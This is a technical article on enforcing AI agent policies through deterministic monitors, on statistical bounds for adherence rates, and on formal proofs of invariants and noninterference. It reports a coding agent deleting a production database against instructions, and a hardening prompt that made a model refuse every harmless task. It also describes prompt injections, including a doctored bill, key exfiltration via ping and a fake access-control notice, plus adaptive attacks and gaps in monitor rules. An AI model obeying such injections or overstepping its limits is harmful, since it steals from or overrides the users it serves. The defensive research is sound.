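# Proof from code and measured adherence rates for AI agent policies enforced in software

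## Agents, policies and two ways to show that a policy is followed

A language model by itself only produces text. An agent is a language model that acts on a user's behalf by calling software tools in a loop. The tools are ordinary functions, such as reading a file or sending an email, and a tool call is the model's request to run one of them with given arguments. The software around the model runs the function, adds the result to the model's input and lets the model continue until it produces a final answer instead of another call. The sequence of actions in one run is its trace.

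People who deploy an agent usually write down, in ordinary language, what it must not do. This text is the policy document. *From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026), a survey from IBM Research, sorts the uses of the word "policy" in AI applications into six families, from privacy law to service-level agreements. For agents with tools, the relevant policies restrict actions, for example by limiting who may receive money, which bookings the agent may cancel, and where data may go.

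Take an invented bank assistant with four tools. `read_file` opens a document in the customer's folder, `add_payee` saves an account to the customer's list of payees, `send_payment` transfers money, and `send_email` sends a message. The bank gives the assistant three rules:

1. Payments go only to saved payees.
2. A payment above 500 needs a confirmation that the platform has recorded.
3. Account data may go by email only to the account holder.

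The platform in the second rule is the bank's own app, which writes a record when the customer presses a button. A statement by the model that the customer has agreed does not satisfy the rule. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a system that takes the same precaution and was tested on airline, retail and banking tasks. Its checks rely on real tool results and on what the user typed, never on the model's own claims.

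Now suppose the customer types "pay the bill in my folder". The bill came from outside the bank, and somebody has added a line to it telling the assistant to send the money to a different account. The request and the bill reach the model as one stream of text, and Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *AgentDojo* that language models lack a formal way to distinguish instructions from data. If the model obeys the added line, that line is a prompt injection, which is text in the data an agent reads that the model obeys as an instruction.

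*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, the University of California San Diego and elsewhere, analyses eleven attacks on agents. In one, text hidden in a code file led Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to read secret keys from a configuration file and send them out by including them in an internet address that it looked up with the `ping` command. Claude Code asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown domains, but not before running `ping`.

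Agents also break policies when no one is attacking them. Baracaldo describes a coding agent that deleted a production database although its user had clearly told it not to make any changes.

### A request in the prompt, a check in code

The user in that case had put the policy in the prompt, which is the easy method. The operator pastes the policy document into the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, and relies on the model to apply it. Baracaldo calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement. It accepts any policy, vague or exact, because the policy only has to be written in prose, but nothing forces the model to comply. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* reports guidance from the SANS Institute, a security training body, and Amazon's cloud division that "the model is never the control." Amazon has an interest here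 because it sells security products, but the database case independently supports the same point.

A failure of this kind can also go unnoticed. Yu and colleagues describe the typical pattern, in which the agent completes the user's task but breaks the policy along the way, and the tool runs the offending call without raising an error.

The alternative is to put a program between the model and the tools. Programmers rewrite the policy, or as much of it as they can, as rules: code that allows or denies each tool call. A deterministic program, the monitor, then checks every call against the rules before the call runs. (Some papers say "gate" or "reference monitor" for the same thing.) Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, write such a check as a function

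g(tool name, arguments, database state) → {allow, reject}

which makes no call to a language model and changes no data. When it returns "allow", the tool runs as usual. When it returns "reject", the tool does not run, and the model receives the reason in place of a result and may try something else.

With the doctored bill, the model proposes a payment to the attacker's account, and the monitor refuses it because the account is not on the list of payees. The monitor never reads the bill, so the wording of the injection does not affect its check. The injection has worked on the model, but the attacker gains nothing from that call. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* likewise does not count a prohibited action as a violation if the system blocks it before execution. Proposed and executed actions therefore need separate rates. The unsafe proposal rate is the share of trials in which the model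 proposes a forbidden action, whether or not it runs. The executed violation rate is the share in which a forbidden action runs. If the model proposed a forbidden payment in 12 of 200 trials, the unsafe proposal rate would be 6 per cent with or without a monitor. A monitor that blocked those calls would reduce the executed violation rate from 6 per cent to zero and raise the adherence rate, the share of trials in which no forbidden action runs, from 94 to 100 per cent.

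Some policies cannot be expressed in code. A program can check an account number against a list, but it cannot decide whether a reply is sycophantic, and Baracaldo concedes that a softer mechanism is the best anyone can do for policies of that sort. Even business policies can be only partly expressed in code. *LEANGUARD* (2026) formalises the written policies of three customer-service domains, but it covers only the "tool-enforceable subset", which consists of 45 rules over 43 tools. Compliance with the rest of the policies still depends on the model.

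### Anderson's three requirements

The idea of a monitor dates back to at least 1972, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Some of those people would write and run their own programs, so a panel considered how to protect secret files from a user who was actively trying to reach them. Its report, Anderson (1972), *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference by any program to data, to a device or to another program against a list of what the user may do. The Air Force had to assume that a user's program might attempt anything, and the operator of an agent is wise to assume the same of a model that reads strangers' documents.

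Anderson attached three requirements to the mechanism, each with a reason.

The monitor must always be invoked. If it does not check some programs, they become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same standard as the monitor. If the bank assistant gets a fifth tool, a general command line that can reach the payment system directly, the three rules no longer protect anything unless the monitor governs that tool too.

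It must be tamper-proof. If an assistant could edit the file that stores the rules, it could remove them, either on its own or because of an injected instruction.

The mechanism must be small enough to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that the first two requirements hold, or that the checks give the right answers. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, explains this to mean that it must be possible to prove the mechanism correct.

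The report applied the test to a Honeywell computer running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own stretch of memory, which made it a sort of reference monitor, but most of the operating system ran with that confinement switched off, so the check was not always invoked. The operating system itself could not serve as the monitor either, because its 200,000–300,000 instructions were far too many to analyze completely. A language model with billions of parameters is even further from meeting the third requirement, that complete analysis be possible, and this is the clearest reason for keeping the decision out of the model.

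Anderson also stated that the concept assumes the system has correctly identified its users, physical security and communications are adequate, and the hardware works. If a thief logged in as the customer, the bank's monitor would allow whatever the customer is allowed to do.

### Two kinds of claim

The bank has two ways to show an auditor that its assistant follows the policy. It can run the assistant many times, on ordinary requests and on doctored bills, and report that the assistant broke the policy k times in n trials. Or it can analyse the monitor's code and report that no run of the program can do X if certain assumptions hold.

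The first claim is a measurement. It can be made about an assistant with a monitor or one with only a prompt, and it does not require understanding the code. The trials exercise the whole system as built, including parts that no one thought to analyse. But they cover only the situations that somebody tried, with the model then in use, and do not show what will happen in the next situation. Anderson met this difficulty with the "tiger teams" that the military sent to break into its own computers. A team that finds flaws has shown that they exist, but when a team found none, Anderson concluded only that the security state of the system was unknown. That conclusion is about right for attacks, because an attacker does not choose his attempts at random, but it is too severe for trials drawn fairly from the situations of interest, which give a statistical bound on the failure rate.

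The second claim is that for every trace t the program can produce, if the assumptions A hold, then X does not occur in t. This can be proved even though nobody can enumerate what a language model will output, because the proof treats the model as a source of arbitrary tool calls and depends only on what the monitor does with them. For example, if the only path in the code to the payment system runs through a test that the recipient is on the list of payees, then no output of the model can lead to a payment to an account that is off the list at that moment. The proof still holds if a newer model replaces the current one, whereas the trials would have to be repeated.

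*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026, mostly at Google DeepMind and Google) describes a current example, a monitor for agents that type commands into a computer. In one illustration, the agent uploads a harmless report to a website, and the monitor allows it. The agent then copies a confidential inventory over the report and issues the same upload command again, character for character. This time the monitor blocks it. The monitor can distinguish the two uploads because it attaches labels to pieces of data, recording how secret or trustworthy their source is, and the "sensitive" label was carried over with the copy. The bank's third rule needs something similar, since the monitor has to identify which text is account data before it can control where the text goes.

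The rules in *Tether* are written in Lean 4, a language for writing both programs and proofs that a computer checks. This lets a policy's author prove an invariant, a statement that holds in every state the system can reach, for example that the agent has no network access once it has read a sensitive file. The guarantee holds only if the system correctly translates the computer's low-level activity into the actions the rules mention ("copy", "upload"). It also depends on a trusted base, meaning everything that must work correctly for the proof to apply to the running system. Sistla and colleagues also ran trials on 344 recorded attack runs and 1,590 benign ones across two benchmarks. These trials exercise the translation step, whose correctness is an assumption of the proof, so the two kinds of evidence complement each other.

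Somebody also has to choose X, however carefully the code is written. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges that enforcing a policy does not establish that the policy captures what its owner intended, and that verifying this remains an open research problem.

### AgentDojo and τ²-bench

Much of the measurement on agent policies uses one of two public test suites, and they test for different troubles.

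Debenedetti and colleagues at ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs built AgentDojo to test agents against attackers. It simulates an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each environment has user tasks and injected goals, and the suite pairs every task with every goal in the same environment. The bank has 16 tasks and 9 goals, which gives 144 of the 629 cases in the first version. In one, the user asks the agent to pay the bill in the file `bill-december-2023.txt`, while the attacker wants as much money as possible sent to his own account. After the run, ordinary code checks the state of the simulated bank to see whether the user's task was done and whether the attacker's goal was met. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as judge because an injection good enough to hijack the agent might also hijack the judge. The attack success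 rate is the share of cases in which the attacker's goal is met. The suite has since grown to over 900 combinations, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

τ²-bench has no attacker. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, most of them at Sierra, a company that deploys customer-service agents, set the agent to work under a written policy, with tools that read and change a database. A second language model plays the customer from a script. There are 115 retail tasks, 50 airline tasks and 114 in telecom, where the customer has tools too and can, say, switch off airplane mode on a simulated phone. The danger is that the agent grants a request that the policy forbids.

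Reddy and colleagues explain that the tools in τ²-bench's airline domain carry out any call whose arguments are well formed. The cancellation tool may check that a reservation exists and then cancel it without returning an error, even where the fare rules in the policy document forbid this. The retail tools mostly check their own preconditions and return an error when these aren't met, so a monitor adds much less there. A τ²-bench figure therefore means little unless the domain is given.

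What the figure measures also matters. The benchmark's own score measures task completion, while *LEANGUARD* measures compliance separately, using the verdicts of its own rules. The benchmark's release matters too, because EvalScope's *tau2 bench*, a documentation page for a testing toolkit, lists a successor, τ³-bench, with a new banking domain and more than 75 corrected tasks.

Suppose the bank has built its monitor, proved that no run can break any of the three rules, and paid a red team, people hired to attack the system, to try the assistant for a month. Are the three rules complete, meaning that they deny every action the bank would want to forbid? If not, how can the bank find the gaps before somebody else does? And how can it combine the proof and the red team's counts into a single statement about the assistant?

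## What a measured adherence rate shows

Suppose the bank's red team runs 288 trials in its month and no forbidden action gets through, so the measured adherence rate is 100 per cent. The true rate, meaning the rate over an unlimited number of such trials, may well be lower. A failure that happens on average once in 200 trials has roughly a one in four chance of not appearing in 288.

### The bound from a clean run

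Let p be the probability that one trial ends in an executed violation. If the trials are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not change the odds in another, the probability that all n of them come out clean is (1 − p)^n. A large p would make a clean run very unlikely. The usual convention is to rule out every p that would give a clean run less than a 5 per cent chance, and the largest p that remains satisfies

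(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This is the 95 per cent upper bound. With more than a few dozen trials, it is close to 3/n, because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small.

The "95 per cent" describes the method. If someone computed this bound for many different systems, it would be too low for at most 5 per cent of them. Saying that this particular assistant has a 95 per cent chance of being under the bound is a different, Bayesian claim, which requires an estimate of p from before the trials.

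Yu and colleagues attacked a simulated bank 288 times to test NOMOS, a monitor that enforces rules compiled from a written policy. No attack succeeded, so the bound is 1.0 per cent. The *Tether* benchmarks include 344 attack runs, and a clean result on all of them would give a bound of 0.9 per cent. But Sistla and colleagues claim a clean record only for runs in which their system could trace every action, so n is at most 344 and the bound does not apply to runs that were not fully traced.

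If 10,000 doctored bills a year reach the bank's assistant, a violation rate of 1 per cent means 100 stolen payments a year. To bound the rate at 1 in 10,000, the bank needs about 30,000 trials without a violation (29,956 by the exact formula). If one trial fails, it needs about 47,000, because the bound is then roughly 4.7/n, where n is the number of trials.

### How many trials 288 runs amount to

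The formula needs independent trials, and the 288 runs in the NOMOS paper are 16 user tasks times 9 injected goals, each run twice. A single template supplied the wording around every injected goal. The model ran at temperature 0, a setting that makes its output nearly repeatable, so the second pass mostly retested what the first had tested. (Only mostly: the agent finished the user's task in 64.6 per cent of cases on one pass and 70.1 per cent on the other.)

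How much this loosens the bound depends on which runs would fail together:

| What counts as one independent trial | n | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Every run | 288 | 1.0% |
| Every pairing of a task with a goal | 144 | 2.1% |
| Every user task | 16 | 17% |
| Every injected goal | 9 | 28% |

If a weakness in one user task would show up under all nine goals, the effective n is closer to 16 than to 288. The clean result doesn't show which row is right, because learning how failures cluster requires observing some.

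Repeated runs tell us even less about the monitor alone. A deterministic program returns the same result for the same call in the same state, so the fiftieth payment to the attacker's account tests nothing that the first did not. Yu and colleagues observe that seven of the nine goals depend on a single check of who receives the money. In 166 of the 288 cases, the model never proposed the attacker's call, so the monitor had no such call to refuse. The model proposed it in the other 122, and the monitor refused it every time. The largest defensible n for estimating how often the monitor lets such a call through is therefore 122, which gives an upper bound of 2.4 per cent.

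A bound holds only for the population that the trials sample. Debenedetti and colleagues wrote AgentDojo's banking tasks by hand instead of drawing them at random from real customers' requests, so it's hard to say what population those tasks sample. The bank could fix this for ordinary requests by sampling its own traffic, but that wouldn't work for attacks.

### Attackers who try again

An attacker who fails can send another bill. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

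1 − (1 − p)^k.

If p is 1 per cent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. Replacing p with the upper bound from a run of n clean trials gives a chance of 1 − 0.05^(k/n) over k attempts. So after 288 clean trials, the bank cannot exclude a 95 per cent chance that at least one of the next 288 attempts gets through.

Even this formula overstates how well the defence holds up, because it treats attempts as draws from a fixed pool. A competent attacker uses an adaptive attack, revising each attempt based on how the defence responded to earlier ones. His tenth attempt is therefore better than his first, and p has no fixed value.

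*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by a team that includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against prompt injections and jailbreaks (attempts by users themselves to get forbidden output from a model). The team attacked each defence with whichever method seemed most likely to work. The automated methods repeatedly generated candidate texts, scored them against the defended model, and kept and revised the promising ones. More than 500 people also attacked by hand in an online contest. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the 12 defences. Under these adaptive attacks, most had rates above 90 per cent.

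Two of the defences work only through the prompt. Spotlighting marks the trusted text with special delimiters and tells the model to attend to it. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time, but an automated search for attacks raised the success rate above 95 per cent for both defences. One successful injection posed as an access-control notice, which told the agent to invite a new user to the Slack workspace before it could do what the user had asked. Repeating the user's request does little to stop such an injection, because the injection claims to serve that request.

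An attacker with a 1 per cent chance of success per attempt would need about 300 independent attempts for a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. The search did far better because the 1 per cent rate measured only how the defence handled a list of old attack texts. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers generous computing budgets to find out whether anyone could break a defence, however much computing it took, so their figures do not forecast how often ordinary criminals will succeed. But the figures show that a near-zero success rate for a fixed list of attacks does not limit the rate for an attacker who has studied the defence.

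A monitor gives this attacker less to exploit. Yu and colleagues tried a version of the attack in which the injected text also claimed that the rules' conditions were met, for instance that the account holder had asked for the change and that the payee was already known. The model proposed the attacker's call in 61 of 144 cases, and the monitor refused all 61. This result is encouraging but weak evidence of robustness, because the people who built the defence also wrote the attack, and the attack did not adapt to refusals. A serious attacker would instead look for a harmful action that the rules allow.

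### Proposals, executions and the scorer

NOMOS reduced successful attacks much more than attempted ones. The model proposed the attacker's call in 42 per cent of cases with the monitor in place and in 49 per cent without it, while attack success fell from 46.5 per cent to zero. If an operator looks only at executed violations, the model's tendency to follow the injection almost half the time will stay hidden until someone adds a tool that the monitor does not cover.

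Test suites sometimes mix the two rates. When Yu and colleagues ran a second model, Llama-3.3-70B, in AgentDojo's Slack workspace, the suite reported attack success in 11 of 105 cases, or 10.5 per cent. In all eleven, the attacker's goal was to invite an outsider, add him to a channel and remove him again. The monitor refused all three calls each time, so the outsider never got in. AgentDojo normally checks the final state of the workspace, but for this one goal it checks the calls the agent issued, so it counted refused calls as attack success.

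The scorer's reading of the policy can change the figure just as much. On τ²-bench's airline tasks, an agent without a monitor broke the policy in 66.3 per cent of its state-changing calls if each change needed its own "yes" from the customer. For the same conversations, the figure was 36.8 per cent if one "yes" covered a whole batch of changes that the agent had announced.

### A prompt and a gate that both score zero

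*The Same Zero* (Yin, 2026), a controlled comparison, shows that an attack success rate reveals little about its cause. It is a small preprint by a single author, who also built the test environment and implemented the defences. In 30 of its 50 scenarios, hostile text in the agent's memory is meant to cause a harmful action, such as a transfer or a file deletion. The other 20 are harmless. Each hostile scenario has 12 attack variants, which makes 360 attack cases per defence. An attack counts as successful only if something actually changes, such as a transfer appearing in the ledger.

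One defence is a hardening prompt that tells the model to ignore instructions in external content and to do nothing risky without an explicit request from the user. Another is a confirmation gate, a monitor that refuses high-risk calls unless the platform has recorded a confirmation, much like the bank's second rule. With DeepSeek's chat model as the agent, the results were:

| Defence | Attack success | Model proposes the high-risk call | Harmless scenarios completed |
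|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 49.2% | 20 of 20 |
| Hardening prompt | 0% | 21.9% | 0 of 20 |
| Confirmation gate | 0% | 49.7% | 20 of 20 |

With zero failures in 360, the zero-failure formula gives both defences the same bound of 0.8 per cent, or a looser one if the 12 variants of a scenario are not counted as independent. But the defences stop attacks at different points. With the gate, the model proposes the harmful call as often as it does with no defence, and the gate blocks the call because the confirmation record is missing and the model cannot write one. With the hardening prompt, the model often names the dangerous tool but leaves its arguments empty, so nothing can run. The model also completes none of the harmless scenarios with this prompt, which the adherence rate does not reflect because an agent that does nothing scores perfectly.

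Yin then let an attacker rewrite each injection over seven rounds, using the reason for the last refusal. By the end, the model behind the gate had proposed the harmful call in 83 per cent of scenarios and the model under the prompt in 37 per cent, but neither defence let a harmful call through. Demanding complete arguments outright also failed to break the prompt. The prompt's record of letting none through may be fragile, but within this environment that is still a prediction. A second model gives some support to the idea that the record depends on the model's tendencies. With the hardening prompt plus a keyword filter, DeepSeek's model proposed the harmful call in 23.3 per cent of cases and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B in 1.4 per cent.

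The same seven rounds show how badly the repeated-attempts formula can fit. A third defence only checked each call's arguments against permitted values. Attack success against it rose from 6.7 to 30 per cent in the second round and then stopped rising. If each round had been an independent attempt with a 6.7 per cent chance of success, the success rate would have reached 13 per cent after two rounds and 38 per cent after seven. The measured rates are rough because there were only 30 scenarios, but the attacker seems to have learned quickly and then run out of winnable scenarios.

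On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the hardening prompt did not stop every attack. Out of 576 attack cases per defence, 25 succeeded with no defence, 11 with the prompt and 3 with the gate, which in this version compared recipients with a list of six known accounts. The difference between 11 and 3 narrowly misses the conventional threshold for significance (p = 0.056), and in AgentDojo's other three environments the gate was not significantly better than no defence. The prompt did not harm ordinary work on the banking tasks, so the collapse in harmless work is best read as a result about one prompt in one home-made environment. The advice to report proposals, executed violations and legitimate tasks completed together still applies more widely.

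### When the policy text drops out

A policy in a prompt can also fail because it may never reach the model. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation grows too long, the software around the model discards or condenses the older parts. *Ghost in the Context* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested how this affects a policy. It used 1,672 points in recorded customer-service conversations, replayed through the memory managers of the agent framework AutoGen, and 324 points in programming sessions from another framework, OpenHands. The test placed a policy either in a protected system area or in an ordinary early message, and varied the length of the history from half to three times the available space.

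The protected policy survived however much of the available space the history filled. When the policy was in an ordinary message, one of AutoGen's memory managers kept it in 15 per cent of cases with the history at half of the space, and in none from three quarters upwards. A summarising manager in OpenHands preserved it until the history filled the space and then weakened it in every case. For example, weakening turns "delete artifacts only if verification Z succeeds" into "cleanup artifacts when appropriate", which permits deletions that the original forbids. These results come from a stress test. In the recordings themselves the history never took up more than about 11 per cent of the space, so nobody knows how often policies are lost or weakened in practice.

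A model that loses the policy may still follow it. In the main behavioural test, five models made no unsafe proposals in a total of 90 runs. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the policy was missing or damaged in only 20 of those runs, and zero unsafe proposals in 20 runs is consistent with a true rate of up to 14 per cent. The tool descriptions also still contained hints of the policy in all 90 runs.

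Smaller comparisons in the appendix suggest the opposite. On document-export tasks with a neutral request, the agent disclosed the secret field in 0 of 24 runs with the policy visible and in 4 of 24 after truncation had removed it. When the final request pushed against the policy, disclosures after truncation rose to 7 of 24. Santos-Grueiro warns against reading these results as proof that the missing policy caused the violations. Keeping the policy in view did not reliably help. In a test of three small open models, the rate of unsafe proposals was 25 per cent when the older text was cut off and 40.5 per cent when the policy was pinned in place. For six commercial models, however, the rate fell from 28 per cent after truncation to 13.7 per cent when the software repeated the exact policy at the end of the prompt.

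With a deterministic guard in front of the tools, no violations were executed in any of these conditions. A monitor keeps its rules outside the conversation, so condensing the conversation cannot erase them. But the zero is almost guaranteed by the way it was measured. The guard and the scorer apply the same coded policy, so the guard blocks whatever the scorer would count as a violation. Yu and colleagues avoided this circularity by scoring the airline and retail runs with a separate, hand-written set of rules, which makes their figures much more informative. With their monitor in place, they found 3 violations in 116 state-changing calls on the airline tasks (2.6 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.9 to 7.3) and 40 in 582 on the retail tasks.

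### Faults outside the rules

All three successful attacks on Yin's gate in AgentDojo were password changes. The rule compared each call's recipient with the list of known accounts, and a password change has no recipient, so the call passed. A proof that no transfer can reach an unlisted account would have been correct but would still have left the password exposed. The trials revealed the gap because one of AgentDojo's nine banking goals happens to be a password change.

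Another fault was in the code around the rule. For the travel tasks, Yin built a gate that allowed a call only if its target appeared in the user's own request, and that stored the targets it had approved. The program kept one record of approved targets for the entire test instead of one per task. AgentDojo's preliminary checks submit the attackers' goals as if they were user requests, so the attackers' targets entered the record and the gate then approved them in the real cases. Yin found the error while auditing the results and reran the test. In a bank, the same error would let a payee approved in one customer's session pass in another's. A proof about the rule would have taken the record's contents as given, whereas the trials ran the code that keeps the record along with the model, the tools and the code that assembles the prompt.

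## How adherence is proved from enforcement code

A proof of adherence starts from a mathematical model of the monitor, simple enough that every possible run is a sequence of steps of a few known kinds. Tether, the monitor for agents that type commands into a computer, is a good example because Sistla and colleagues print all of its definitions. Its model has a state, a list of actions, a set of rules, and a transition that connects them.

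### State, actions, rules and transition

The state S = ⟨T, P, σ⟩ holds the information about the run so far that the rules can check. T is the label of the agent's context, which is the model's current input text. P records whether the agent has ordinary or administrator privileges, and σ maps every file and network address to a label. Each label combines a confidentiality level, which rises from Public through Internal and Sensitive to Secret, with an integrity level, which is either Trusted or Untrusted. The proof below uses only confidentiality.

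There are eleven actions. The monitor runs each command in a disposable layer over the file system, records the command's requests to the operating system, and translates them into these actions. It holds back outgoing network requests until the rules have allowed every action so far, and it commits the file changes on the same condition. An allowed action changes the state as follows:

| Action | Change to the state |
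|---|---|
| Read a file, or receive a network reply, into the context | The context's label rises to at least the source's label |
| Write to a file | The file's label rises to at least the context's label |
| Create a file | The new file's content takes the context's label |
| Copy, concatenate, or download to a file | The destination takes at least the source's label, and the context's label stays the same |
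| Delete a file | The file's labels drop to the lowest level |
| Send from the context, or upload a file | None |
| Gain privileges | P changes |

A rule looks at the state and the proposed action and returns "allow" or "deny". The one that matters most here is

on read(src, key): if σ[src, key].C ⊑ Sensitive then allow, else deny

where ".C" picks out the confidentiality half and "⊑" means "no higher than". When several rules match an action, a single denial is final. When none matches, the policy that Sistla and colleagues tested allows the action.

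The transition combines all this. If δ(S, a) is the state that the table gives for action a, then

step(S, a) = δ(S, a) if the rules allow a in state S, and step(S, a) = S if they deny it.

Suppose the agent follows an injected instruction to read `.aws/credentials`, a file of access keys that the policy labels Secret. The monitor denies the read, and the state doesn't change. The agent then copies the file to `scratch/notes.txt`. The rules allow this because copying a file doesn't show its contents to the model. But the copy is also labeled Secret, so the monitor denies the agent's attempt to read it.

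### One invariant, proved by induction

One example is the invariant that secret data never enters the agent's context. In terms of labels, this means that if T.C ⊑ Sensitive at the start, then T.C ⊑ Sensitive in every reachable state. There are infinitely many traces, so checking each one is impossible. A proof by induction requires only two finite checks.

The first concerns the start. Before any action, T has its initial value, which is at most Sensitive by hypothesis.

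The second concerns a single step. Suppose T.C ⊑ Sensitive after k actions, and let a be any action whatever. If the rules deny a, the state does not change, so T.C ⊑ Sensitive still holds. If they allow it, there are three cases:

- The action reads a file r into the context. The new context label is the higher of T and σ(r). T is at most Sensitive by supposition, and σ(r) is at most Sensitive because otherwise the rule above would have denied the read. The higher of two such labels is still at most Sensitive.
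- The action brings a network reply into the context. The policy has a matching rule for network sources, and the same argument applies.
- The action is one of the other nine. None of them changes T.

So the invariant survives step k + 1, and therefore it holds for traces of every length.

This step of the proof covers "any action whatever", so it does not depend on which action the language model was likely to propose, what the model had read, or who wrote that text. It holds even when an attacker controls the model and knows every rule, and it does not use the violation rate p from the previous section.

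The first case relied on no other rule being able to override the read rule. The tested policy combines four smaller policies and allows an action only if all four allow it. Sistla and colleagues prove separately that adding a permissive rule never overrides a denial and that the order of the rules makes no difference. A failed step in a proof also shows which action needs a rule. Without the rule for network replies, the second case would fail at the receipt of a Secret reply.

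Because the induction covers only labels and the file's owner cares about the data, Sistla and colleagues also prove that no data labelled Secret at the start flows into the context. Their definition of flow does not refer to the changing labels. The result is plausible for files, because every action that moves data between files also moves the label. But an upload changes no labels, including the receiving server's, and the rules allow a Secret file to be uploaded to a server on the same machine. If that server stored the file and returned it on a later request, the monitor would judge the reply by the server's own label, which is Public unless someone has set it higher. Under the printed definitions, the secret would then reach the context, so the theorem can hold only if its notion of flow excludes such round trips.

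### The seven invariants and the proof checker

The tested policy has 24 rules. Seven protect secrets and trusted files, six protect system files, ten govern the network and one governs privileges. The main theorem covers seven invariants, for any starting state and a trace of any length:

| Invariant | What holds on every run |
|---|---|
| No secret access | If the agent starts without Secret data, none enters its context |
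| No tainted escalation | Once the agent has seen Sensitive, Secret or Untrusted data, it cannot gain privileges |
| System integrity | The agent cannot change, create or delete a protected system file, apart from listed exemptions |
| No tainted protected edits | Once the agent has seen such data, it cannot change even the exempted files, except caches |
| No exfiltration | Secret data reaches only local hosts, and Sensitive data only those and the application's own services |
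| Host blocklist | Nothing goes to a blocked host |
| Host allowlist | Where a task declares its hosts, the agent contacts no others except local hosts and the application's services |

The two "tainted" invariants also depend on the fact that no action lowers the context's label, as can be seen from the transitions. After the agent reads one untrusted page, the restriction therefore lasts for the rest of the run.

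The two host invariants are much easier to prove, because each follows from the rules for a single action. Both are true of the published policy but restrict nothing there, because its blocklist is empty and its list of declared hosts is a wildcard that matches every address. That remains the case until someone fills in those lists for a particular task.

A person proving all this on paper would have to work through combinations of 24 rules, eleven actions and a long list of exemptions, and a tired reader could easily miss an error in one of the many routine cases. Sistla and colleagues had a language model draft the proofs. Nobody needs to trust the model, because Lean's kernel, a small program, checks every step and rejects any proof with a gap in it. The team also used the kernel to recheck the invariants each time it revised the policy. The monitor runs the same Lean definitions that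 the theorems are about, so no programmer has to copy the proved rules into another language. The kernel does not check whether a theorem is worth proving, as the empty blocklist shows.

### Properties that a monitor can enforce

A monitor observes a single run as it happens and can intervene only by refusing the next action. Sistla and colleagues, citing Schneider (2000), *Enforceable Security Policies*, note that it can therefore enforce only safety properties. Every breach of a safety property shows in a finite part of a single run, and nothing later in the run can undo it. For example, a payment to an account that is not on the bank's list of payees is such a breach, and the monitor prevents it by refusing the call that would complete the payment.

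"The assistant eventually pays every bill that the customer approves" is a different kind of property, because no finite part of a run can violate it. However long a bill has gone unpaid, the assistant may still pay it. A monitor also cannot make the model propose a payment. A safety proof doesn't show that the agent is useful, because a monitor that refused every action would satisfy all seven invariants in the table.

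Secrecy raises another difficulty because a single run can't show whether an answer depended on a secret. Suppose a landlord asks the bank's assistant whether a customer is a suitable tenant, and the assistant answers "yes". To find out whether the answer depended on the customer's balance, one would have to know what the assistant would have answered if the balance had been different. Noninterference requires that changing the secret inputs changes nothing an outsider can observe. It is a hyperproperty, a property of sets of runs instead of single ones. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2010) is the standard reference.

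Sistla and colleagues concede that Tether cannot guarantee noninterference precisely. For example, a script might write to a public file only when a secret number is large. When the number is small, the file stays unchanged, and anyone who looks at it learns that the number is small. If the rules allow the script to read the number, the monitor records the read but has no write to refuse, so the file keeps its Public label.

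### Noninterference for agent programs

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, prove noninterference for LLMbda, a small programming language for writing agents. A program in LLMbda can prompt a language model, run the code that comes back, and copy or clear the conversation. Every value carries a label, and so does the program's current position. Everything the program does inside a branch selected by a secret counts as secret. If such a branch tries to add a message to a public conversation, the interpreter stops the program, because the message's presence would reveal which branch ran.

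The theorem concerns an observer who may see some labels and not others. If two starting points differ only in the data hidden from him, the theorem guarantees that the probabilities of the outcomes he can see could be made equal for both starting points just by letting the program finish more often. If the program always finishes, these probabilities are already equal.

Induction along a single run cannot prove this, because the claim compares two runs. Garby and colleagues therefore introduce a modified version of the program that skips each computation as soon as it touches hidden data and puts a blank in its place. They prove that this version behaves identically from both starting points, because it never uses the data in which they differ, and that it reaches every observable outcome at least as often as the original does. The same set of probabilities therefore bounds the original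 from both starting points, which is what compatibility means. Lean also checked this proof, and the theorems apply directly to the interpreter that calls the language model.

The full name of the property is termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference, and each adjective concedes something.

"Probabilistic" means that the guarantee is about frequencies. A language model samples its text, so two runs with different secrets will often produce different outputs by chance, and one pair of runs can neither confirm nor refute the theorem. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, point out that when a property compares distributions, no finite sample is conclusive evidence of a breach. The theorem also assumes that the language model's replies follow a fixed distribution, given the conversation so far. A provider that carried memories from one conversation into another would violate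 this assumption.

"Termination-insensitive" means that a secret may affect whether the program finishes. In LLMbda a failed label check stops the program, which counts as not finishing, so a refusal can leak information. For example, a program that finished only when the balance was above 10,000 would satisfy the theorem while revealing whether the balance was above that amount. Garby and colleagues prove a limit on this leak. The distance between the distributions of observable outcomes under two secrets is at most the average of the two probabilities of not finishing. If the program stops in 2 per cent of runs with one secret and 4 per cent with another, the distributions differ by at most 3 percentage points.

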